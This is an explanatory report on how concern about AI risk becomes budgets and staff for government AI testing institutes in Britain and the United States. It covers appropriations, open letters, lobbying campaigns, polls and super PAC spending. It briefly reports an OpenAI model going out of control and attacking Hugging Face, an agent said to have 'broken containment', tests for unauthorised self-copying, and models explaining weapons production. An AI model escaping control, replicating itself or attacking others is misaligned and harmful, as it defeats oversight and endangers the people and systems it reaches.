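# Attention and money for AI safety: how support for public funding is built, and whether alarming events change the staffing of government AI institutes

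## What are government AI institutes, and who decides how many people they employ?

Government AI institutes are public bodies that test the most capable AI systems, study their risks and advise governments on them. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025 (the UK institute, for short). The United States also set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, inside its Commerce Department. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026 (the US center, for short). Unlike the other two, the European Commission's AI Office also enforces the EU's legal rules for general-purpose AI models.

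Government AI institutes are publicly funded, so people who want more testing try to turn alarm about AI into budgets and jobs. Debate about whether they succeed often fails to distinguish four things: attention to the risks, a politician's promise, money that an institute can spend, and specialists at work. Attention may not lead to more specialists, because the process can fail at any step in between.

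### What the institutes do and cannot do

The AI Security Institute lists its main tasks as testing leading systems before and after release, researching safeguards, and advising policymakers in Britain and allied countries. It also funds outside researchers, with more than £15 million in grants. Its testers examine, for example, how much a model helps someone planning a cyberattack, or whether it could copy itself without permission. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and have got models to explain how to make chemical and biological weapons.

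The US center does similar work within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Developers often give the center models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see capabilities the safeguards might hide, according to NIST's (2026) announcement of new testing agreements. Some testing can take place in classified settings.

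All of this depends on the companies' consent. Neither the companies nor other federal offices have any legal duty to act on what the US center finds, and the UK institute has no direct regulatory powers either, as the news outlet Transformer pointed out in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In 2026, the Commerce Department used export control rules to restrict Mythos and Fable, two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The center seems to have tested one of them days earlier but to have had little influence on the decision. In a British parliamentary exchange transcribed by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that pre-release testing had not stopped Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over three million sexualized images. An institute can find a fault and recommend a remedy, but in most countries either another body is responsible for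 blocking a model or no one is.

### Attention and the people who try to use it

Salience is how much weight people give an issue relative to other issues, which is different from their opinion about it. For example, AI has low salience for a voter who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous but chooses a party for its policy on rents.

A salience event is an accident, disclosure, summit or publication that sharply raises attention for a time. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that one of its own models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. The next day, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, cited the attack at a House hearing as proof that the US center's work was urgent, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

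An expert convening brings specialists together to agree on a problem or proposal and present it to people with power or money. The International AI Safety Report is a large example. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led its second edition, with guidance from 100 experts from 30 countries. According to Westminster Brief, a member of the House of Lords quoted one of its findings to a minister on the day it was published and asked for another convening, a commission of experts under the UK institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

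### Requests and promises

Attention to AI safety does not increase a budget until somebody makes a specific request. In Britain, the technology trade association techUK asked for more money for the UK institute in its submission before the autumn 2026 Budget. In Washington, Obernolte told the July hearing that the US center would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Ministers and legislators decide whether to take up such requests, and most requests probably fail because no minister or legislator does. A sponsor can also withdraw a request, as Obernolte had already done with a committee amendment for $100 million, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount.

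Officials often answer a request for resources with a promise, or something weaker. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed at the hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. He named no sum and could not have committed one, because Congress controls federal spending. A British chancellor who announces a sum is in a stronger position, because the government normally has the votes in Parliament to approve it. Even so, a change of leader or a rival claim on the same funds can undo a promise in either country.

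### The American budget route

The president starts the yearly budget process by sending Congress a request, which is only a proposal. For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested $853.9 million for NIST, which would be a cut of more than half from the previous year's $1,847.1 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). But in the previous round, the president sought cuts of 24 to 57 percent at the science agencies, and Congress rejected most of them, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

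Congress then works with two kinds of law, and many overstated headlines come from confusing them. An authorization creates a program or sets how much Congress may spend on it. An appropriation provides the money, normally for one year. H.R. 9363, the House bill that Obernolte sponsored, would authorize $20 million a year for the US center, but it would not fund any new hires unless Congress also passed a separate appropriation.

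Appropriations are also usually late. The fiscal year begins on 1 October, but the president did not sign the 2026 act for Commerce and the science agencies until 23 January 2026, after a record government shutdown. When no appropriation is ready, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at roughly last year's funding level and usually bars them from starting anything new. A continuing resolution covered these agencies for all of fiscal 2025. An office that hopes to double in size cannot make the job offers it needs to on stopgap funding.

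Congress gives NIST its money in a few large accounts, and the act does not specify how much the center gets. The account for scientific and technical research held $1,249.2 million in 2026. The appropriations committees say how they want that money divided in an explanatory statement that accompanies the act. For 2026 they set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's research and measurement work on AI, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through the US center. Because "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, NIST could spend $6 million on the center and still comply with the statement.

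In practice the committees have some control over how the money is spent. Federal Budget IQ notes that agencies under the act must submit a spending plan within 45 days, and that they need the committees' approval before they cut an activity named in the statement or shift its money elsewhere. A NIST director who wanted to underfund the center would have to do it in view of the people who write his next budget. This makes the full $10 million likely but not guaranteed. The ceiling also doesn't limit money from other sources. Transformer reported that the center has a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, which brings it to about $15 million for the year. The appropriated part has been $10 million for three years in a row, as much because of congressional procedure as because of anyone's view of AI.

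### The British budget route

In Britain the main decision comes every few years in the Spending Review, when the Treasury negotiates each department's budget. The 2025 review set aside £86 billion for research and development over four years, as UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* records. Of this, £58.5 billion went to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the UK institute's parent department at the time. DSIT then divided its share among individual bodies. Its plan, published that October, gave the institute £240 million, or £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025).

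The £240 million plan lowered the institute's yearly budget by 9 percent before inflation, from £66 million in 2025/26, although ministers presented it as an investment. DSIT said in a footnote that the sum was enough to maintain current operations. It also warned that all the figures were "a guide" and reserved the right to move money away from programs that underspend. An institute that recruits slowly can therefore lose the money for posts it hasn't filled.

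The annual Budget can add to a Spending Review settlement. In October 2026, after a run of security incidents involving AI models, the government announced a further £120 million for the institute. techUK's *Budget Bytes* welcomed this as something techUK had asked for, but neither techUK nor the press said how many years the money would cover. Parliament has to approve departmental spending each year, though it hardly ever changes the figures. In Britain, the institute's funding is at greater risk from decisions within the government. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). DSIT had allotted the institute £60 million a year.

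Still, the British route gives an institute's managers a rough idea of their budget four years ahead, while American managers know theirs for a year at most, and sometimes for only part of one. That difference is likely to matter to someone deciding whether to leave a secure job at a technology company to join an institute.

### From money to a person at a desk

Once the money is available, the institute's managers and their parent department decide how many posts to open and at what grade. Part of any increase goes to computing or grants, and a hiring freeze can keep a funded post empty. In *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, NIST offered guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits as well as federal jobs, so the number of people working on the center's projects may differ from the number on its payroll.

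Pay also affects staffing, because candidates can turn down an offer. Kratsios told the House hearing that the experts the center needs could easily earn more in private companies, and that he wanted an organization able to bring them in for "tours of duty". The UK's AI Security Institute partly addresses the problem by offering technical recruits a "technical talent allowance" on top of a civil service base salary, according to its careers page, though it calculates its pension contribution (28.97 percent) on the base salary alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes getting around the problem in the United States with a federally funded research center, a type of body that can recruit from the same pool as industry.

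A candidate who accepts a job may still need security clearance. At the UK institute, the requirement varies by role, and some roles need no clearance. The two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but a researcher who has just moved from California could qualify for a technical post and still not for the clearance that some of the work requires. Since the July reorganization, a new OneGov Delivery Agency, which the institute does not control, has been responsible for both government recruitment services and security vetting.

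People who take jobs at the institutes may not stay. In April 2026 the US center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lost the job four days after starting. Representative Khanna noted this in a letter to the commerce secretary (Khanna, 2026), and Transformer attributed the removal to the White House. In Britain, Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported a warning from Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, that civil servants leave when governments reorganize at random. New money may also take time to lead to hiring. In late November 2026, a month after the government announced the extra £120 million, the UK institute's careers page showed no open technical roles, so the money had not yet visibly produced vacancies, though the institute may recruit in rounds.

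### How large the institutes are now

| Body | Figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £66 million | 2025/26 | Research and development allocation (DSIT) |
| UK institute | £60 million a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned allocation, "a guide" (DSIT) |
| UK institute | £120 million | October 2026 | Addition in the Budget, number of years not stated (techUK) |
| UK institute | More than 100 people | Undated web page | Technical staff only, by its own count (AI Security Institute) |
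| UK institute | Roughly 100 people | May 2026 | All employees, by a press count (The Star) |
| US center | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Ceiling in the explanatory statement (Federal Budget IQ) |
| US center | About $15 million | Mid-2026 | Appropriation plus half of a two-year loan (Transformer) |
| US center | Under a third of the UK staff | Mid-2026 | Press estimate, no official count (Transformer) |
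| EU AI Office | No verified figure | – | – |

The two British headcounts cannot both be right, because the institute employs policy and operations teams as well as technical staff. The press probably reported the number of technical staff as the total. The institute's own number may also be out of date, because the same web page still lists it under the abolished DSIT and gives its funding as £66 million a year. None of the counts is in full-time equivalents, where two half-time employees count as one.

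Press comparisons of the two budgets differ because journalists chose different figures from this list. The Associated Press put the US center's budget at about one-eighth of the British one in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), while Transformer reported that the UK institute had almost six times the center's funding. Neither outlet explained its calculation, but both are easy to reconstruct. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million, eight times the $10 million appropriation. The older £66 million is about $89 million, which is 5.9 times the center's $15 million with the loan included. A commentary in Mint compared £66 million with $10 million, which makes the UK figure nearly nine times as large.

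The best comparison for the current year is £60 million for the UK institute against $10 million for the center, a ratio of eight. Counting the loan raises the center's figure to $15 million and lowers the ratio to a little over five. Neither ratio includes the £120 million. If the government spread that evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the UK institute would have £100 million a year, about 13 times the center's present appropriation.

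## How do advocates try to turn expert meetings and press attention into money?

A private donor can fund an idea soon after hearing it. Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research within weeks of a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico where researchers discussed the risks. Governments take longer because a minister or a congressional committee has to adopt a request and carry it through a budget. The US center's appropriation stayed at $10 million for three years while advocates published letters, briefed legislators and placed experts in government offices, often without asking for money.

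### Open letters

Officials and journalists often cannot judge a technical claim about AI, but they can see who has signed it. Organizers of open letters count on well-known signatories to attract press coverage, and on that coverage to make officials respond.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. They called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. The signatories also made a less well-known request for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research", but they gave no amount and did not say which government should pay.

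Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was short enough that people who disagreed about remedies could sign it, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did. But it contained no funding request for a finance ministry to accept or refuse. The two letters probably added to the concern that led to the Bletchley summit that November.

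The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed alongside ordinary employees. When Willison (2026) wrote about the letter a few days later, it had 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories were asking the government to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to begin one now. Such tools would cost money, and the US center could plausibly build some of them, but the signatories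 did not specify a sum or an agency in their central request.

Most of the responses were further statements. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed the letter and used it to argue for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a September letter, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026). Regulators or companies could meet all of these requests without any money going to the US center.

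One writer did use the summer's events to argue for a specific sum, $3 billion, which is 300 times the center's appropriation. The argument appeared in August in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* (2026).

### A scientific report written for governments

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and his colleagues, reviews the evidence on what AI systems can do and what could go wrong, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. It is harder for a minister to dismiss as campaigning than an open letter, because governments themselves commissioned it at the Bletchley summit and nominated experts to advise on it.

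The writers deliberately make no policy recommendations, so they do not ask for money either. They supply evidence that other people can cite when they ask for it. When the second edition came out in February 2026, a peer requested a commission of experts, which would have produced more advice but not necessarily more testing.

The UK institute provides the report's secretariat, so the report takes up some of the institute's staff time. Ministers added £120 million to the institute's budget eight months after the second edition. The report may have helped prepare them for that decision, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the year's security incidents.

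### Coalition letters to Congress

Letters to congressional committees address the budget much more directly. Their organizers try to show legislators that companies, universities and campaigners who usually disagree want the same thing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, has helped organize most of the letters about the US center.

| Date | Request | Signers | Large AI developers among them | What followed |
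|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2024 | $47.7 million more for NIST's research account, fiscal 2025 | More than 80 | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon | A continuing resolution for the whole year; the center stayed at up to $10 million |
| 21 October 2024 | A law authorizing the center by the end of the year | More than 60 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | No law |
| 15 May 2025 | The same $47.7 million, fiscal 2026 | 24 | Anthropic | Up to $10 million for the center |
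| 21 April 2026 | More money for NIST and the center, no sum named, fiscal 2027 | 26 | None | Undecided in late November 2026 |

In its March 2024 budget submission, NIST asked for an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), ARI and their partners asked the appropriators to grant the increase in full. This is a sensible technique, because the agency has already justified the sum and the committees know which account it belongs in. But the request covered all of NIST's AI work, so even if Congress had granted it, NIST could have spent much of the money outside the center.

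By the following spring the technique was harder to use. NIST had not yet submitted a budget for fiscal 2026, and President Trump's outline did not mention its AI work, so Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and 23 other signatories reused the previous year's number. The 2026 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its partners gave no number. Its wording had also changed to suit a different government. In 2024 the coalition wanted NIST to have the funds to "safeguard, regulate, and promote" AI. Two years later the signatories no longer mentioned regulation and wrote instead about America's technological edge and the administration's AI Action Plan.

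ARI presented the 2026 appropriations act as a success. In *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, MacKenzie welcomed a rise in NIST's budget from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion and recalled that ARI had led a coalition letter asking for more funding. But the center got no more than the $10 million it already had. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows that funding for the laboratory programs in its research account fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. The account grew because Congress added $405.3 million for projects that its members had chosen, many of them outside NIST. The letter may still have helped protect NIST's AI work from deeper cuts, since the president had asked for much less.

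Companies have been more willing to support authorization than appropriations. Google and Meta signed the letter that the trade association ITI (Information Technology Industry Council) and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) organized to get the center into law, but they signed none of the three letters about money in the table. By October 2024, committees in both chambers had approved bills with support from both parties, but Congress did not pass a final version before its term ended, so the sponsors had to start again. *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of endorsements from Senator Young's office, shows that he and Senator Cantwell had reintroduced their bill by February 2026, with praise from another software trade association.

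Legislators who already support a bill can use these letters to show that it has backing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech leaders, AI innovators underscore importance of AI Safety Institute* publicized an earlier coalition letter in the week the committee was due to consider the 2024 bill. This may be a letter's most useful effect, but it depends on having a sponsor.

Companies also have reasons to want a well-funded center. In June 2026, Altman went to Washington to ask Congress for more money for the Commerce Department's testing. On the same trip he argued against requiring government approval before a model's release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). OpenAI wanted the department to hire more scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. A center that tests models by agreement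 restricts a developer much less than a regulator that can refuse a license. OpenAI's support for the center may well be sincere, but it is also part of an argument against stricter rules.

### Briefing legislators one at a time

ControlAI, a London campaign group, sends staff to talk to legislators individually. The group says most lawmakers have never heard about superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people) or its risks, and expects many to support action once someone explains the problem.

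*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author, gives the fullest account of the campaign. Between December 2024 and May 2026, about three staff members, who started with no contacts in Parliament, held more than 160 meetings with British politicians. By the end, 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce roughly 80 signatures, so perhaps a third of the total came by other routes.

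Emails from the public seem to explain few of the lawmakers' signatures. lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers led directly to only five to ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails for each. ControlAI, however, says on its website that lawmakers support the campaign in part because they have received thousands of messages.

Members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI wrote the post and let ControlAI comment on a draft, as they acknowledge. The counts are easy enough to check, but their judgment that the campaign is unusually cost-effective deserves more caution. They compare it with Zero Hour, a climate campaign that took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians, and with the Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign that had far more staff and helped bring about the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI recruited supporters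 faster than Zero Hour but has not yet won a law. The conversion rate also lacks a comparison group, and politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more receptive than those who decline.

ControlAI has asked these politicians for regulation. Its statement cites the warning that AI company heads signed in 2023 and calls on Britain to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Two debates in the House of Lords followed. In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote. The government considered existing rules sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. By late July the campaign still had a little over 125 supporters and was led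 by Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords (Fortune (2026)).

The campaign did not ask for a change to the UK institute's budget, so it is unsurprising that it has had no documented effect on it. Its supporters are mostly backbenchers, while ministers and the Treasury decide what the institute gets. According to lgonza's count of official disclosures, the AI industry and its allies had at least 530 AI-related meetings with ministers from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Backbenchers can put pressure on ministers, as Anneliese Dodds, one of the signatories, did when she complained about the testing of Grok. Backbenchers who wanted more testers could use the same opportunities to ask about the institute's budget.

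ControlAI has since extended the method to the United States and Canada. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers, and several parliamentary hearings followed.

### Specialists on loan to government offices

Few congressional offices employ anyone with a technical background in AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit founded in 2022, recruits and trains people with that background and pays for them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, usually for a year or two. An adviser who works in an office can explain a problem while a bill is being drafted, which is more useful than a briefing months earlier. Horizon does not ask Congress for a particular policy or amount of money.

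In October 2023 Politico published an investigation of the program, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for the fellows through Horizon. Some of the fellows worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Critics told Politico that the foundation was in effect buying influence, and that the fellows drew legislators' attention toward speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that legislators would adopt licensing rules that favored large developers, some of which had ties to the foundation.

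Horizon replied that it was nonpartisan and did not push any particular policy. It said its funders had no role in choosing fellows or deciding where they worked, and that fellows took instructions from the offices that hosted them. Defenders of the program could also point out that outside organizations have paid for scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s, through fellowships run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Without such programs, offices would depend even more on what company lobbyists told them.

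Both accounts could be accurate. A donor does not need to instruct fellows if the program attracts people who already share the donor's concerns, and an office may still be better informed with such a person than with no specialist. To find out how much difference the fellows make, a researcher would have to compare offices that had a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but did not get one. Politico's reporting could not provide that comparison.

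There is even less evidence of an effect on budgets. The two committees that Politico named approved the 2024 bills to authorize the US center, but more than 60 companies and other organizations were also asking for authorization. Neither committee can appropriate money, so a fellow who wanted to influence the center's budget would be better placed with the appropriations committees.

### What two field experiments measured

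A campaign's own record is weak evidence of whether lobbying works, because advocates tend to approach people who are likely to agree. Researchers can avoid this bias by randomly choosing whom a campaign contacts.

In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), the political scientist Daniel Bergan tested whether emails from a bill's supporters affect how legislators vote. He worked with groups that supported a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire. Supporters emailed randomly chosen legislators, and the campaign left a control group alone. Legislators who received emails were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The sample was small, so the true effect could be a good deal smaller.

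Bergan's experiment is evidence that ordinary messages can change votes on a bill already before a legislature, but it is much weaker evidence about budgets. New Hampshire's lower house has 400 members with small districts and hardly any staff, so an email probably counts for more there than in Congress. The legislators were also voting yes or no on a rule that cost the state little. But a few appropriators decide the US center's allocation in negotiations, and more money for the center leaves less for something else.

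In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether congressional offices are more likely to meet people they know to be donors. A liberal advocacy group, CREDO Action, asked 191 offices for meetings about a bill. Everyone who would attend had given money to political campaigns, but only some offices, chosen at random, were told this. The others were told only that the visitors were constituents. The member of Congress or the chief of staff agreed to a meeting in 12.5 percent of the offices told about the donations, compared with 2.4 percent of the others. When meetings with other senior staff are included, the offices told about the donations agreed between three and four times as often.

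The result gives some support to the worry behind the Horizon dispute, that money makes it easier to be heard. But CREDO Action's visitors were campaign donors, while Open Philanthropy was paying for staff, which may work differently. Kalla and Broockman also didn't measure what members did after the meetings. A donor might meet a chief of staff and still fail to get $10 million added to an account. Even among offices that knew about the donations, most did not make a senior person available.

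### Asking for concern and asking for a sum

Politicians can express concern as soon as they are asked, without taking money from any other program. This may be why ControlAI found so many signatories and why members of Congress were quick to endorse "Pacing the Frontier". A request for a specific sum in a specific budget line is harder to grant, because officials have to weigh it against other uses of the money. But they can write such a request into a bill, and anyone can check afterward whether they did.

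The think tank IFP has made the most detailed request of this kind for the US center. It listed the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gave the center and estimated how many people each would need. It put the cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads, then added support staff, computing and contracts. The total was up to $84 million a year for a center that could do everything in the plan, and $26 million for a limited version. The four main groups of tasks account for $52 million of the larger figure, which implies about 150 technical staff at $350,000 each. IFP said Congress could raise the center's appropriation, or the Commerce Department could shift funds within NIST's research account, about 70 percent of which IFP considers flexible.

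A costing like this could help with the uncertainty that led Representative Obernolte to withdraw his $100 million amendment in June 2026. For a similar reason, he also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Babin, had said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed, but that he wanted to settle the number later. Although its members clearly agreed that the center needed more, the committee then unanimously approved the bill with the authorization unchanged at $20 million a year.

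Asking for a specific sum does not guarantee success either. The coalition asked twice for $47.7 million and did not get it. A request carries more weight when it comes from the administration. According to IFP, the president's budget request for fiscal 2027 included $27 million for the center, with $11 million as a base and $16 million to expand its testing of advanced and Chinese models. That would be well over twice the center's present appropriation, even though the same budget would cut NIST as a whole. By late November 2026, the House had passed only three of the twelve regular spending bills for the year and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A continuing resolution was in force until 11 December, so the center had not yet received the increase.

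## Does public worry about AI reach the people who write budgets?

Members of Congress might fund AI testing because their voters want it, even if no campaigner briefs them. Most Americans have concerns about AI but put several other issues ahead of it when they vote. The main election polls of 2026 covered AI laws and data centers but not money for testing.

### How many people worry, and how many vote on it

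Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, when Pew surveyed 11,201 people. It then changed little: it was 51 percent in August 2024 and 50 percent in June 2025, when the sample was 5,023.

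The sharp rise came before the Bletchley summit and before the US center existed. The question is also very broad, so someone who fears losing a job to AI and someone who fears an engineered pandemic give the same answer.

Gallup asked a harder question in a spring 2025 survey of more than 3,000 adults. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Respondents had to weigh the rules against slower development, but not against spending tax money or losing another public program.

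Salience is harder to measure because the result depends heavily on the question asked. The table compares figures from Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), an AP-NORC poll in KSAT's *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (2026), and exit poll results from NBC and CBS. The NBC results come from Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, and the CBS results come from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) and its overview (CBS News, 2026).

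| Poll | What voters judged (paraphrased) | AI or data centers | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, October 2026, registered voters | Whether each issue was very important to their vote | 44% | The economy, 84% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026, registered voters (KSAT) | Whether it should be a high priority for the next Congress | About 40%, for new AI laws | The cost of living, about 80% |
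| NBC exit poll, November 2026 (Nazzaro and Frazin) | How much it mattered to their vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major | – |
| CBS exit poll, November 2026 (CBS News) | Whether it was a major factor | More than half | The cost of living and government corruption, about 90% each |
| CBS exit poll, November 2026 (CBS News) | The single most important issue on a list | Not in the top two | The economy, then the state of democracy |

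People rated each issue separately in the CBS poll, so they could call all of them major, and many did. When they had to choose one, the economy came first. AI is probably an issue that many voters care about but few put first. In Pew's ranking, it came eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy. Pew's list of ten issues before the 2024 election did not include AI, so there is no earlier figure to compare. Adding it suggests that pollsters now take it more seriously.

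In the AP-NORC poll, about half of registered voters wanted Congress to make reducing the budget deficit a high priority, more than wanted new AI laws. That is awkward for anyone who wants new spending.

### What the exit polls measured

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cited the NBC result in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* as a sign that voters had given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. That reading is generous, because news reports differ on what voters were rating. Nazzaro and Frazin described the subject as data centers, while the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* described it as AI and data centers together. CBS reported a very similar result for "AI data centers". American television networks have long shared exit poll questions, so the NBC and CBS figures may come from the same question and may not be independent.

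The difference in wording matters because a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of a rogue model could both call "AI data centers" crucial, but only the second has a reason to want more people testing AI models.

In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 percent opposed building data centers in their communities, according to the organizers' article in Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. When the researchers asked people to explain why in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Another 13 percent expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale.

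At most about one respondent in eight gave a reason in the category most likely to include fear of dangerous AI systems, and many of those may have meant something else. This probably understates the fear of such systems, because respondents were explaining their views of a data center. CBS News found that a majority of voters think AI does more harm than good, and that these voters opposed a data center in their community. Voters who expect AI to help society were more open to one.

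Even Brendan Steinhauser, a safety advocate who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, emphasized worries other than safety. He told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI and of rising energy prices. In Ohio, where voters approved 21 local restrictions, the pollster Keith Durkin pointed to household electricity bills and grid reliability, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

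Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to The Free Press Journal, which is strong evidence that people will act on their dislike of data centers. But local officials can satisfy those voters with a moratorium or a limit on energy use, neither of which requires federal money for testing.

### The money spent on the elections

Companies and investors also tried to influence who would sit in the new Congress, mainly through super PACs. These are political action committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate their spending with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is almost eight times what Congress gives the US center in a year.

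The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors.

Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The company itself gave millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of the money went toward elections.

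The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for the House in June 2026. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not show that voters rejected AI safety. Bores later argued that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

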